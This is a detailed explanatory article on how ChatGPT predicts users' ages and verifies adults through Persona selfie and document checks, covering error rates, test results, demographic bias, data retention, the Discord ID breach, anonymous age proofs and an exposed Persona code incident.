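Adults mistaken for minors are easier to find than minors mistaken for adults, because the adults complain. Within days of the January rollout, TechRadar reported that more than a few adult subscribers had been put in the teen version, and that this had been happening since OpenAI began testing the feature a couple of months earlier. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one Reddit user wrote. Another threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

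TechRadar suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on topics that interest teenagers might all raise the risk of being mistaken for a minor, even for people who had long paid for the Pro plan. It inferred this from the signals OpenAI had listed, and no published data confirms it. The inference is plausible, and it would mean that some adults are misclassified more often than others. A 20-year-old student who asks about exams at one in the morning would probably be at greater risk than a 45-year-old who uses ChatGPT for contracts at ten in the morning, and students already make up a good part of the grey zone.

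Complaints can't show how often the model mistakes adults for minors. With this many users, even a very low error rate would produce thousands of angry posts, and a high rate could go partly unnoticed because some adults never ask ChatGPT for anything the teen version restricts. Minors whom the model takes for adults don't complain, so a company that adjusted its cut-off in response to complaints would keep loosening it.

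### What a stricter cut-off would cost

A rough estimate of the size of the two groups can start from the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Reuters reported in January 2026. Subtracting the reported 100 million minors leaves 700 million adults. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, but the January total better matches the period of the 12 percent figure.

Suppose the model wrongly accepts 12 percent of minors, as reported, and wrongly rejects 5 percent of adults. Suppose OpenAI then tightens the cut-off, so that false acceptances fall to 5 percent and false rejections rise to 15 percent. All of these rates except the 12 percent are invented.

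| | Original cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12 million | 5 million |
| Minors in the teen version | 88 million | 95 million |
| Adults in the teen version | 35 million | 105 million |
| Minors' share of flagged accounts | about 72% | about 48% |
| Share of all users in the wrong version | about 6% | about 14% |

The stricter cut-off keeps 7 million more minors out of the adult version but puts 70 million more adults in the teen version, or ten adults for each minor. By the earlier rule, the change is worthwhile only if putting a minor in the adult version is at least ten times as bad as putting an adult in the teen version. Many people would accept that trade-off for erotica, but it is much more doubtful for ordinary conversation, which is another reason to use separate cut-offs for the two.

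At the original cut-off, the model is wrong about 1 adult in 20 and about 1 minor in 8, but it misclassifies nearly three times as many adults as minors because there are seven times as many adults. The same imbalance would worsen the laboratory results. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which had equal numbers of minors and adults, about 94 percent of the speakers the full system flagged were minors. With the same error rates and ChatGPT's mix of users, that share would fall to about 68 percent, and the system would flag some 43 million adults.

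The last row of the table shows why any single accuracy figure that OpenAI might publish could mislead. The stricter cut-off protects more minors, but it more than doubles the share of users in the wrong version. Treating everyone as an adult, with no age prediction, would misclassify only 12.5 percent of users, fewer than the stricter cut-off does, but it would let in every minor who wanted to get in.

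Any adult placed in the teen version might also turn to Persona to verify their age. If one in five of them wanted the restrictions lifted, also an invented share, 7 million people would have to take a selfie or photograph a document under the original cut-off, and 21 million under the stricter one.

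## Checking age with a selfie or an identity document

An adult whom OpenAI has placed in the teen version of ChatGPT can leave it by sending Persona a selfie, an identity document or both. If OpenAI had required every user of "Naughty chats" to verify their age, it would probably have used the same procedure. The number of minors who pass a selfie check depends heavily on the minimum estimated age OpenAI accepts as adult, and OpenAI has not published that threshold.

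### From the settings menu to a result

The user opens Settings, then Account, then Age. The Age page shows only whether ChatGPT treats the account as under 18 or as adult, and the user can't edit their birth date there. After the user selects "Verify age", Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona may ask for both in Italy, which has its own legal requirements.

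For the selfie, the user takes a live picture of their face with a phone or webcam. For the document, the user uploads a photo of identification such as a passport, driving licence, national identity card or residence permit. The document must be valid and show the holder's full name, birth date and face, but the user may cover the document number. Persona reads the birth date and compares the face on the document with the selfie.

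OpenAI then receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the pictures. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or over, ChatGPT removes the teen restrictions, sometimes after a short delay. A document can also help a 17-year-old, because OpenAI uses the verified birth date to move the account to the adult version once the user turns 18.

A user who fails the check may stay in the teen version, but where the law requires a check, OpenAI may restrict access to ChatGPT until the user passes. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, an error message to try again later can mean that the user cancelled before finishing. A message to contact support can mean that the user has reached the limit on failed attempts, though OpenAI doesn't give the limit.

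OpenAI doesn't offer the "Verify age" option to accounts it already identifies as adult, so a universal check would have required opening the option to many more people. At the illustrative 5 percent rate of false rejections used earlier, they would have included 665 million adults and the 12 million minors whom the software had mistaken for adults. OpenAI already notifies some users that they must verify their age by a deadline, and it could have sent such a notice to everyone who wanted the setting. A temporary fault in the phone apps has shown the option to some ineligible users, but they still can't take the check.

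Teenagers whom OpenAI has moved to the adult version too early can also take this check. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, they can start it by selecting "I'm under 18" when they get the message about new features. Parents can't take it for them. This corrects a false acceptance only if the teenager wants the restrictions back, which a 16-year-old hoping to use "Naughty chats" would not.

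### What ties a document to its holder

A user who submits both a document and a selfie goes through face recognition. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from age estimation. Face recognition compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, while age estimation analyses one picture and produces a number for the person's age.

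An identity document gives a birth date, so it shows whether its owner is 18 even when they are close to that age. The user could submit someone else's document, which the comparison with the selfie is meant to catch.

OpenAI advises people whose computer has no camera to use another device, but lets those who can't take a selfie at all submit only a government document. This is reasonable, since they would otherwise have no way to prove their age, but it leaves Persona without a live face to compare with the one on the document. Persona can establish that the document looks genuine and belongs to an adult, but not that the adult is the person using ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page describes no substitute for the comparison.

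Persona has other tools, according to a company statement summarized in the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025). They include checks against national databases, reading the chip in a passport, and extra checks on the user's device, email address and phone number. A database or a chip can show that a document is real, but not that it belongs to the person using it. A phone number registered to the same name would be better evidence of that, though weaker than a matching face. Persona also uses a unique token to attach each result to an account, but this doesn't show that the document belongs to the user. OpenAI has not said which of these tools it uses, if any.

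A successful match shows only who was in front of the camera during the check, and people can sometimes fool these checks or pass them with someone else's help.

### How software estimates age from a face

Persona describes a three-stage process. First, software checks the lighting, sharpness and size of the face, and prompts the user to adjust the camera if the picture is poor. Next, a neural network on Persona's servers estimates the person's age from the picture. The network was trained on more than a million pictures, which Persona says it and its technology partner collected with consent and without using customers' data. Finally, the system applies rules that the client company sets, including the cut-off age, what happens to people below it and whether the rules vary by country.

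Persona estimates the user's age, but OpenAI, as the client, decides whether an estimate of 19 is high enough to pass. The technology partner is Paravision, which announced in December 2025 that it had built the age estimation technology with Persona.

Any such network has to judge age from appearance, which varies for many reasons besides age. Hanaoka and colleagues list lighting, focus, sun damage and inherited features such as jaw shape. They illustrated the problem with 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself every day since 2000. The algorithms in their original test nearly always overestimated his age, typically by about five years, and the error often persisted across decades of pictures.

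The estimates also fluctuated from day to day. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, they varied considerably between frames even while he sat almost still.

Trying again after failing helps a minor only when some of the error is random. For a minor with a 10 percent chance of passing, five attempts raise the chance to 41 percent if all the error is random, but don't raise it at all if the error comes entirely from the minor's looks. Real errors are a mixture of the two, so the unpublished limit on failed attempts affects how strict the check is.

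### Checking that the face is live

An accurate age estimate is no use if the camera is pointed at a picture of someone else. Liveness software checks for signs of a screen, a sheet of paper or a mask, and some versions ask the user to move. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a presentation on NIST's age tests, described liveness detection as outside the tests' scope but usually necessary in practice.

Liveness checks can also wrongly accept a fake or reject a real person. NIST measured both errors in a separate test in 2023. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, it scored software on the share of fakes accepted when set to reject 1 percent of real users, and on the share of real users rejected when set to accept 1 percent of fakes. Different companies' software did best against different kinds of fake, so a single figure for "liveness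 accuracy" would mean little.

Persona's system passed two tests in Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, one using a still image in place of a live selfie and the other using deepfake software or an AI-generated image. The trial published only a pass or fail for each scenario, not the number of attempts, so the results show that the protection exists but not how often it fails. According to the company, the testing laboratory iBeta has certified Persona's liveness check at the first two levels of an international standard.

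### What Australia measured

The most useful public evidence on Persona's age estimates comes from the same trial. Between April and June 2025, testers sent Persona's software 2,222 pictures of people whose ages they knew. They included more than 1,100 selfies of people aged 14 to 23, along with pictures from a trial in schools. The testers compared each estimate with cut-offs of 13, 16 and 18 without a safety margin, so anyone the software estimated to be 18 or over passed the 18 cut-off.

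| Actual age | Pictures tested | Passed as 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 226 | 8% |
| 15 | 72 | 10% |
| 16 | 135 | 34% |
| 17 | 167 | 53% |
| 18 | 360 | 74% |
| 19 | 353 | 63% |
| 20 | 204 | 75% |
| 21 | 48 | 96% |
| 25 and over | 121 | 100% |

The check was about as accurate as a coin toss for 17-year-olds. More than half of them passed, so the software's typical estimate for that age was at least 18. It also rejected between a quarter and just over a third of adults aged 18 to 20. It was much more accurate for people younger than 17 or older than 20.

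The 19-year-olds failed more often than the 18-year-olds, which is odd because they should generally look older. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since each group had more than 350 pictures. The two groups' pictures may have differed in some other way, such as quality, so the exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable.

The results in schools were similar but came from far fewer people. There, 13 of 22 pupils aged 17 passed as adults, as did 13 of 40 aged 16.

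These results are compatible with a small average error, because overestimating a 17-year-old's age by one year is enough to classify them as an adult. Persona's estimates for 17-year-olds in the main test were off by only 1.5 years on average. Paravision (2025) advertised an average error of 1.56 years across the trial as the lowest of any company, ahead of 1.66 for the runner-up. Persona acknowledges that the trial was not designed to rank companies. If Paravision's claim is right, the figures for 17-year-olds are more worrying, because OpenAI could not expect to fix the problem by switching to a competitor.

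Rare errors can also be far larger than the average suggests. Persona reports that its software estimated one 15-year-old in the trial to be 62, an error too large for any plausible safety margin to catch.

The trial's evaluators still judged the performance good for a commercial system and comparable to people's ability to tell whether someone is above an age limit, which they put at roughly 60 to 70 percent accuracy. But they wrote that reliable age checks would need a margin of at least two to three years, with a document check for anyone who fell within it. They also rated the product one step less mature than Persona had. The test covered the version available in mid-2025, and Persona may have improved it since.

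### Differences by skin tone

The trial used software to sort the pictures by skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest, to type VI, the darkest. The average error was 1.4 years for types I and II, 1.5 for types III and IV, and just under 2 for types V and VI. The results at the 18 cut-off show the direction of the errors:

| Skin type | Minors who passed | Adults refused |
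|---|---|---|
| I–II | 14% | 28% |
| III–IV | 17% | 24% |
| V–VI | 23% | 10% |

The software seems to have judged people with darker skin to be older. Persona points out that this bias sometimes favoured them, and it did favour adults at the 18 cut-off, since fewer had to provide a document. But it also gives dark-skinned teenagers less protection from an adult setting. The group was small, with 24 of 105 minors passing and 10 of 101 adults refused, and the trial did not adjust these figures for age differences between groups. A group with more 17-year-olds would have had more false acceptances whatever the participants' skin tone.

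### NIST's larger tests, which don't list Persona

NIST's age estimation program tests software on about eleven million photographs from US government files, including visa applications, arrests and border crossings. Companies submit their software voluntarily, and by August 2025 the results covered 33 algorithms.

Hanaoka and colleagues measured what happens when a website accepts anyone who looks at least 25 and asks everyone else for other evidence. They used photographs taken in immigration offices and averaged the results across both sexes and six regions of birth, so that no large group dominated. The best algorithm let through 2 percent of 17-year-olds, the median was about 8 percent, and the worst let through 52 percent. The choice of supplier therefore matters a great deal, even with a seven-year margin.

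The strictest algorithm accepted only 10 percent of 20-year-olds, so the other 90 percent would have needed another check. Office photographs are also easier to judge than many selfies. Hanaoka and colleagues found more false acceptances with lower-quality pictures, which suggests somewhat worse results for phone selfies taken in dim light.

Most algorithms wrongly accept more girls than boys as old enough. One from Yoti, which the NYU Stern Center named as OpenAI's contractor in 2025, accepted 12 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia as 25 or over, but only 2 percent of boys. Accuracy also varied by region. For people aged 14 to 30, Hanaoka reported average errors ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa.

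Persona reports a smaller gap between the sexes in a set of about 200,000 pictures from an outside partner. For people aged 18 to 24, its average error was 2.4 years for women and 2.2 for men. That doesn't show whether girls pass more often than boys, because an average error counts guesses too high and too low alike. For this reason, Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using average error to judge how well a system enforces an age limit.

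NIST doesn't seem to have published age estimation figures for Persona. Persona lists NIST among the organizations that have evaluated its age estimation and its wider range of age checks, but neither Persona nor Paravision appears among the developers in NIST's August 2025 results. Neither is named as a new entrant in three later reports from the trade publication Biometric Update: *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*; *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*; and *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers results from May 2026. NIST also tests face recognition and liveness software, so Persona may have been referring to one of those tests.

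Age estimation is improving overall. In the May 2026 results, the newest algorithms had smaller errors and smaller differences between demographic groups. However, this general trend can't establish how well the software behind ChatGPT's check works.

### The safety margin above 18

A website might set its cut-off well above the legal age because the software can misjudge a person's age. Suppose its estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. About two-thirds of estimates would then fall within 3 years of the person's real age.

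With a cut-off of 18, someone who has just turned 17 passes if the software guesses at least one year too high. This happens about 37 percent of the time, since one year is a third of a standard deviation. With a cut-off of 25, the guess must be at least eight years too high, which happens about 0.4 percent of the time.

| Actual age | Passes with a cut-off of 18 | Passes with a cut-off of 21 | Passes with a cut-off of 25 |
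|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

The safety margin means that many adults just over 18 must show an identity document. With a cut-off of 25, about 95 percent of 20-year-olds must do so, as must half of those who have just turned 25. The selfie option then mainly benefits people in their thirties and older, who can avoid showing a document.

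An error of 3 years is a reasonable assumption because it corresponds to an average error of about 2.4 years, close to what Persona reports for people aged 18 to 24 in its largest set of pictures. The average errors in Australia were smaller, but 53 percent of 17-year-olds passed there, compared with 37 percent in the example. This is partly because the Australian group included people who were nearly 18, and partly because the software tended to overestimate the age of 17-year-olds.

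Persona recommends a margin of 2.5 to 3 years, which would put the cut-off for an adult setting at about 21. The Australian trial didn't test that cut-off, but it did test people four years below lower ones, and 8 percent of 14-year-olds passed a cut-off of 18, while 3 percent of 12-year-olds passed a cut-off of 16. The example's 9 percent for a 17-year-old facing a cut-off of 21 is therefore plausible, or perhaps a little high. But faces probably change less between 17 and 21 than between 12 and 16, which would make the older group harder to judge.

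Persona reports that with a cut-off of 25, none of the under-18s it evaluated passed, but only about 2 percent of people aged 18 to 20 did. Nearly everyone in that older group would therefore have had to use an identity document.

The cut-off age could have mattered more for "Naughty chats" than the choice between a prediction gate and a universal check. The earlier comparison of those designs assumed that the selfie or document check was wrong 5 percent of the time. That is far too low for a selfie alone if the minors are 16 or 17 and the cut-off is 18. At the Australian rates, about 44 of 100 such minors would pass a universal selfie check. With a prediction gate, 12 would get in without a check and about 39 of the other 88 would pass the check, for a total of about 51. The universal check would keep out only about seven more minors, and it would require a selfie from every adult. With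 a cut-off of 25 and Persona's reported results, a universal check would admit none of the 100, and a prediction gate would admit only the 12 who were not checked.

### Who has to use a document

The share of adults who need further evidence of their age because of a margin depends on who takes the check. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated this share for a service that everyone from 18 to 71 was equally likely to use. With a cut-off of 25, it was between 4 and 14 percent, depending on the algorithm, which a company could easily accept.

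The adults OpenAI sends to Persona are probably much younger on average, because students are among the people age prediction is most likely to mistake for teenagers. Many of them could also pass for 17 in a selfie, and would have to show a document.

Persona usually starts with a selfie and asks for an identity document only if the estimated age is close to the limit or the picture is poor, according to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's product summary, *Persona*. OpenAI may have chosen the same arrangement, but its help page states only that the methods depend on the country. It is therefore unclear whether a user estimated to be 19 passes at once or must also show a document.

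In January 2026 OpenAI promised adults a "fast, simple" way to confirm their age with a selfie. If the cut-off for the estimated age were low, most young adults would need only the selfie, but if it were high, many would also have to show an identity document. Neither OpenAI's help pages nor Persona's account of its software gives the cut-off for ChatGPT or the error rates among its users. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether the check is a serious barrier to 17-year-olds or lets half of them through.

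If a selfie check wrongly classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, they could keep the adult version for the next three years, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on verified accounts. Its help page lists no exception for people who verified with only a selfie.

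## What personal data the checks collect and who keeps it

Age prediction uses data that OpenAI already holds about its users, while age verification sends new pictures to Persona. OpenAI's seven-day limit for deleting these pictures is longer than Persona's own default, and users can't confirm that they are deleted.

### Data from people who never asked for a check

OpenAI predicts ages even for people who have never asked for adult content. Its help page gives only examples of the signals it uses, so there may be others. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists prompts, uploaded files, device details and general location among the data the company may use to give someone an "age-appropriate experience", but this doesn't show that the age model uses all of them.

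OpenAI doesn't ask for consent to use any of this data. Where no law requires it to sort users by age, it relies on "legitimate interests", a ground in European law that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the intrusion. Europeans have a right to object, and OpenAI gives an email address for objections.

Proton, a privacy company that sells a rival chatbot, calls age prediction "AI surveillance" because ChatGPT classifies people by what they discuss and when. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* adds that such a system keeps accumulating data, which also helps improve the model.

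Age prediction produces a new piece of data about each person, an estimated age, which they didn't provide and which may be wrong. OpenAI uses this estimate for more than sensitive topics; for example, it shows no advertisements in accounts it predicts to be under 18. However, prediction collects less data from most adults than asking all of them for a document would, and OpenAI already stores conversations and their times so that users can return to them.

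Verifying with Persona stops OpenAI from studying a user's habits to predict their age, but accounts already identified as adult don't get that option, so most adults can only object in writing. Those who can verify must give Persona an image of their face or passport.

### What Persona receives and what OpenAI gets back

Persona may receive more than the picture. Its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers checks carried out on a client's instructions, lists data that Persona may collect for an age check, including the user's IP address, device details, approximate location, details of their account with the client and how long they took to finish. Persona may also consult mobile phone companies, credit bureaus, utility companies and government registries. It doesn't need all of this for every check, and OpenAI has not said which items its own check uses.

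| Data | Who holds it | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and usage records | OpenAI | As long as needed; usually within 30 days of the user deleting them |
| Selfie or picture of a document | Persona | Within 7 days of verification |
| Facial measurements from a selfie-only check | Persona | Deleted once there is a result |
| Device, location and phone company data | Persona | Deleted once there is a result, unless the client asks for longer |
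| Birth date or age estimate | OpenAI | No specific period |

The 30-day rule has exceptions for security, fraud and legal duties. It is also unclear from OpenAI's retention rules whether deleting a conversation changes an age estimate based on it.

An 18+ setting needs only a yes or no, so OpenAI could ask for less than a birth date. Persona already sells a service, Relay, that works this way. According to Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026), Relay sends the business a result such as "pass" or "fail", and Persona then deletes the supporting information. OpenAI has a use for a 17-year-old's birth date, because it moves the account to the adult version at 18, but it has no such need for a 40-year-old's.

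Even a check that returned only a yes or no would require a picture, and some critics object to making such requests normal. Malwarebytes predicted that adult mode would make uploading an identity document "feel routine" and that the practice would spread to forums on reproductive health or politics. Proton made a similar argument about chatbots in general after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

The objection applies mainly to a universal check, because a check that few people encounter does little to make uploads routine. The habit is already spreading. About half of US states had some online age verification law by August 2026, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. OpenAI would have added to an existing trend, although ChatGPT's size would have made the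 addition large.

### Seven days or immediately

OpenAI says uploads are deleted within seven days, but by default Persona deletes all personal data as soon as the check has a result. Persona's clients may have it keep some data longer to investigate fraud, as long as they tell users when asking for consent.

The two rules are compatible. OpenAI may have asked for a longer period than the default, or seven days may be an outer limit that Persona rarely reaches. Discord, a chat platform that briefly tried Persona in early 2026, also told users in Britain that Persona might store their information for up to seven days. But *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said it was "deleted immediately" after each check. The period also varies by client. Cash App's *Biometric Privacy Policy* gives 14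 days for face data that Persona handles for the payment service.

OpenAI's promise is narrower than Persona's default in one respect, because it mentions the document and the selfie but not the device details or anything Persona obtains from a phone company or credit bureau. Persona's policy also sets a limit of up to three years for keeping face scans, but that limit applies to its separate identity verification service, not to age checks.

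A short retention period matters because thieves can take only what a company still has. Suppose 7 million people a year verify their age, as in the earlier illustration, and their uploads are spread evenly over the year. If Persona keeps each upload for the full seven days, it holds about 134,000 people's pictures at any moment. It would hold twice as many with a 14-day rule, all 7 million after a year if it never deleted anything, and almost none if it deleted them immediately.

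### A verified adult and their conversations

A check could also tie a person's identity to conversations that OpenAI considers very private. In September 2025 Altman wrote that an AI account may be one of the most personally sensitive accounts people ever have, and argued that conversations with AI deserve similar protection to conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

The risk a check adds depends on what OpenAI already knows about the user. OpenAI collects a name, contact details and payment information with an account, so it can usually identify a paying subscriber without any check, and verification adds a confirmed birth date. A document check adds more risk for someone who uses the free version under an invented name, because it gives Persona their legal name and a token that links the result to the account. Until Persona deletes the document, anyone with access to both companies' records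 could link the name to the conversations.

The link is much weaker after deletion. If 700 million adults had birth dates spread evenly over 60 years, about 32,000 of them would share each date. A birth date alone therefore doesn't identify anyone, but it might when combined with a town and an occupation, which people often mention to a chatbot.

The conversations pose a greater risk to users than the age record. OpenAI may disclose information about a user's interactions to authorities when the law requires it, and someone who stole the text of erotic chats could often work out who wrote them. Even an age check that revealed nothing about the user would not reduce either risk.

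Altman conceded that asking adults for identification is a "privacy compromise". He accepted it because OpenAI couldn't apply different rules to teenagers without separating them from adults, and because he thought minors needed significant protection from a new and powerful technology. He also said that OpenAI had consulted experts. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that he added on X that he didn't expect everyone to agree.

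These reasons are strongest for the dangers Altman was discussing, such as a teenager asking about suicide. They are weaker for adult mode, because OpenAI itself would have created the risk to minors by offering erotica. But adults who want erotica can decide whether it is worth a selfie, whereas adults whom the software wrongly puts in the teen version must choose between a selfie and a restricted chatbot even though they asked for nothing new.

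### Promises that users can't check

Jason Kelley of EFF told Malwarebytes's podcast that once a website asks for such information, "there's no way to know" what the company that runs the check does with it. EFF also says a user can't verify that a company has erased a file or that nobody copied it first.

Companies have reasons to keep these promises. The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate Persona and take action against it, and Persona's clients could leave if it misled them. Independent auditors can inspect systems that users can't see. But users have little power of their own. Persona's policy requires US residents to give up the right to join a class action, including over face scans, and few people would sue alone over one selfie. Persona also directs most privacy requests to the client, so a ChatGPT user who wants to know what happened to a passport picture must ask OpenAI,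 even though OpenAI never received the picture.

In February 2026 researchers found some of Persona's code exposed online, which gave users another reason for doubt. The theft of documents from Discord a few months earlier is more relevant to retention, because thieves took the pictures themselves.

### The theft of Discord users' documents

In October 2025 Discord revealed that someone had broken into a customer support system it used and was trying to extort money from the company. Discord estimated in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the intruder might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which a contractor had used to review appeals about age. The intruder may also have taken names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff. Passwords and ordinary Discord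 conversations were not affected.

The number of documents exposed in the Discord breach and its cause are both in dispute. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million pictures of documents, while Discord said 70,000 users were affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. That would be about 29 pictures per user, so counting pictures instead of people can't explain the gap. Discord had a reason to give a conservative figure, and the hackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate theirs.

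Discord blamed 5CA, a support contractor, for a breach. 5CA said that nobody had hacked its systems and that it hadn't handled government documents for Discord, and suggested that "human error" might be responsible, according to Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*.

Malwarebytes described the victim as Discord's age verification partner, but the thieves got the pictures from customer support. A checking company can delete every file on time and still have no control over a copy that a user sends elsewhere. Automated checks make mistakes, and people who complain may send a passport to the support desk. The passport is then stored with their name, email address and account of the problem, in a system built to let many employees and contractors read messages and look up old cases.

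Appeals also collect identity documents from people who had hoped to avoid showing them. EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) warns that errors in face estimates can push users into appeals that require identification, and that some people don't look like the photo on their document. Any check with a high error rate therefore creates a store of documents somewhere, even if its designers meant to rely on selfies.

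ChatGPT's arrangement avoids the worst of this problem by sending users who dispute an age prediction to Persona rather than to OpenAI's support staff. Discord has also moved its document checks to specialist companies. But Persona's check can fail too, and OpenAI then tells some users to contact support. If one of them attached a picture of a passport, OpenAI's general rules for communications would apply to it, and Persona's deletion would not remove it. OpenAI's privacy policy lists customer service companies among those that may receive personal data. Persona asks people who contact it about privacy not to send copies of their identity documents, but OpenAI's help page on age prediction gives no such warning.

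### Estimating age on the user's device

Running the age-estimation software on the user's phone reduces the risk of theft, because the picture stays on the phone and the service receives only the result. In February 2026 Discord began requiring this of the companies that estimate its users' ages from their faces, and said that Persona "did not meet that bar", according to EFF. ChatGPT users' selfies also leave their devices, because Persona estimates age on its servers.

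If the estimate ran on the user's phone, there would be no central collection of faces to steal. The company's promise would also be easier to test, because a researcher can watch what an app sends but can't look inside a company's servers. The estimate wouldn't be more accurate, so many young adults would still need a document. The service would also have to trust a result from a device the user controls, and a teenager who wants to get in has a reason to tamper with it.

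### A proof of age that carries no name

A signed proof of age could replace both the selfie and the document at the point where someone uses a website. vrypan (2026), in *What's wrong with EU age verification*, a blog post, explains the basic method. It has three steps:

1. A trusted organization, the issuer, checks a person's age once. It then creates a short statement that the holder is over 18, with an expiry date but no name.
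2. The issuer adds a digital signature, a code that only its secret key can produce, and sends the signed statement to the person's phone.
3. A website tests the signature with a matching public key. It doesn't need to contact the issuer, which never learns where the person used the proof.

In this simple version, if a person shows the same signed statement to several websites, the websites could track them by comparing signatures. One solution is to give each phone a batch of statements and use each one only once. Websites then can't match the signatures, but an issuer that kept a list of them could still recognize one if a website shared it.

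A zero-knowledge proof closes that gap by letting the phone prove to the website that it holds a valid statement without showing the statement or its signature. In the traditional form, which EFF describes as a series of challenges, the phone commits to the hidden information and the website then sends mathematical questions that only someone with valid information can answer reliably. A cheat with an even chance on each question would get 20 in a row right about once in a million attempts. Newer versions compress the exchange into a single message. In July 2025 Google announced that it had made its code for such proofs freely available (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*).

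The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is the European Union's age verification app. The European Commission declared the app ready in April and asked member countries to offer it by the end of the year (*Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026). A bank, post office or digital identity provider may issue the proof of age, and a website receives only a yes or no, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). Seven countries, including France, Italy and Spain, are running pilots. PPC Land's *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use* reported that the other 20 had no timetable beyond the year-end target, which the Commission can't enforce.

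The app's strongest protection, zero-knowledge proofs, was also late. The European Commission's *EU age verification solution* describes the app as based on these proofs, but EFF reported in August that they worked only in a demonstration version that most people can't get. In April iPhone users were due to receive batches of single-use statements instead, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* noted that countries may leave out zero-knowledge proofs because the technical rules only recommend them.

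EFF opposes the whole approach. It argues that an issuer could track every use of a proof, and that a government could press the issuer to cut someone off from the internet. Corby, who heads the trade association for age verification companies, replied that EFF was blaming the technique for bad deployments. He wrote that a well-designed system keeps the issuer from learning where people use their proofs, and that outside auditors can check this. The association's members sell these checks, but Corby is right about tracking, since the website in vrypan's example never contacts the issuer. He doesn't address the issuer's power to refuse someone a proof, which better mathematics can't remove.

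OpenAI's help page lists only selfies and government documents, so ChatGPT users can't yet use a proof of age that doesn't identify them. That could change in Europe, where *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that a proposed law would extend age checks to AI services. With such a proof, users could unlock an adult setting without sending Persona anything. They would still have to prove their identity to an issuer, and Tech Policy Press' *The EU's age verification fix creates more problems than it solves* argues that this means sharing biometric data at least once. OpenAI would still hold the conversations, and it would have to decide whether to stop predicting the ages of people who had shown a proof.

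The hardest problem is that the proof is anonymous. A proof that reveals nothing about its holder can't show that the person presenting it is the person it was issued to, as the security consultant Paul Moore argued in TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*. The Commission replied that it also relies on parents, and that the app is meant to prevent "unintended exposure" to unsuitable material. That aim is reasonable for a child who might stumble on a pornographic website, but it is less helpful for "Naughty chats", because a teenager would have to find the setting, turn it on and then ask for erotica.

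## The exposed Persona code and OpenAI's sanctions screening

Ten days before Android Authority reported on "Naughty chats", three security researchers revealed that Persona had left source code online where anyone could read it. They also pointed out a separate server whose name linked OpenAI to a "watchlist" database. Within days, people were claiming that Persona passed ChatGPT users' data to the US government.

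The exposed code doesn't support that claim. The server appears to do sanctions screening, which compares customers' details with government lists of people companies may not serve. This is not an age check, but it probably gives Persona the names of many ChatGPT users who never take one.

### Discord's trial and the exposed code

The researchers became interested in Persona because Discord tested its age checks on a small number of British users in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn’t secure* reported that Discord had told users they might be "part of an experiment", then quietly removed the notice. The notice caused alarm because thieves had stolen images of Discord users' documents only a few months earlier. L33tz's *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* reported that the researchers then looked for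 a way around the check.

On 16 February they reported finding 53 megabytes of code, in 2,456 files, for the dashboard that Persona's business customers use. The code listed 269 possible checks of 14 types, according to PC Gamer's *Security researchers claim Persona, the provider behind Discord's UK age verification 'experiment'*. One was named "SelfieSuspiciousEntityDetection", with no explanation of what makes a face suspicious. The dashboard also had tools for comparing faces with pictures of politicians and for reporting suspicious activity to financial intelligence agencies in the US and Canada.

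Companies usually compress a website's code before sending it to a browser, which makes it hard to read. A source map is a file that restores the readable version so that programmers can find faults. *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) explained that a Persona engineer had left source maps on a test server set up on 4 February. Persona shut the server down on the day of the researchers' post, 24 minutes after its security team heard about it.

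The server's address was on a domain that Persona had set up for government customers. The researchers described it as authorized under FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the assessors had examined a different group of servers, which did not expose the files.

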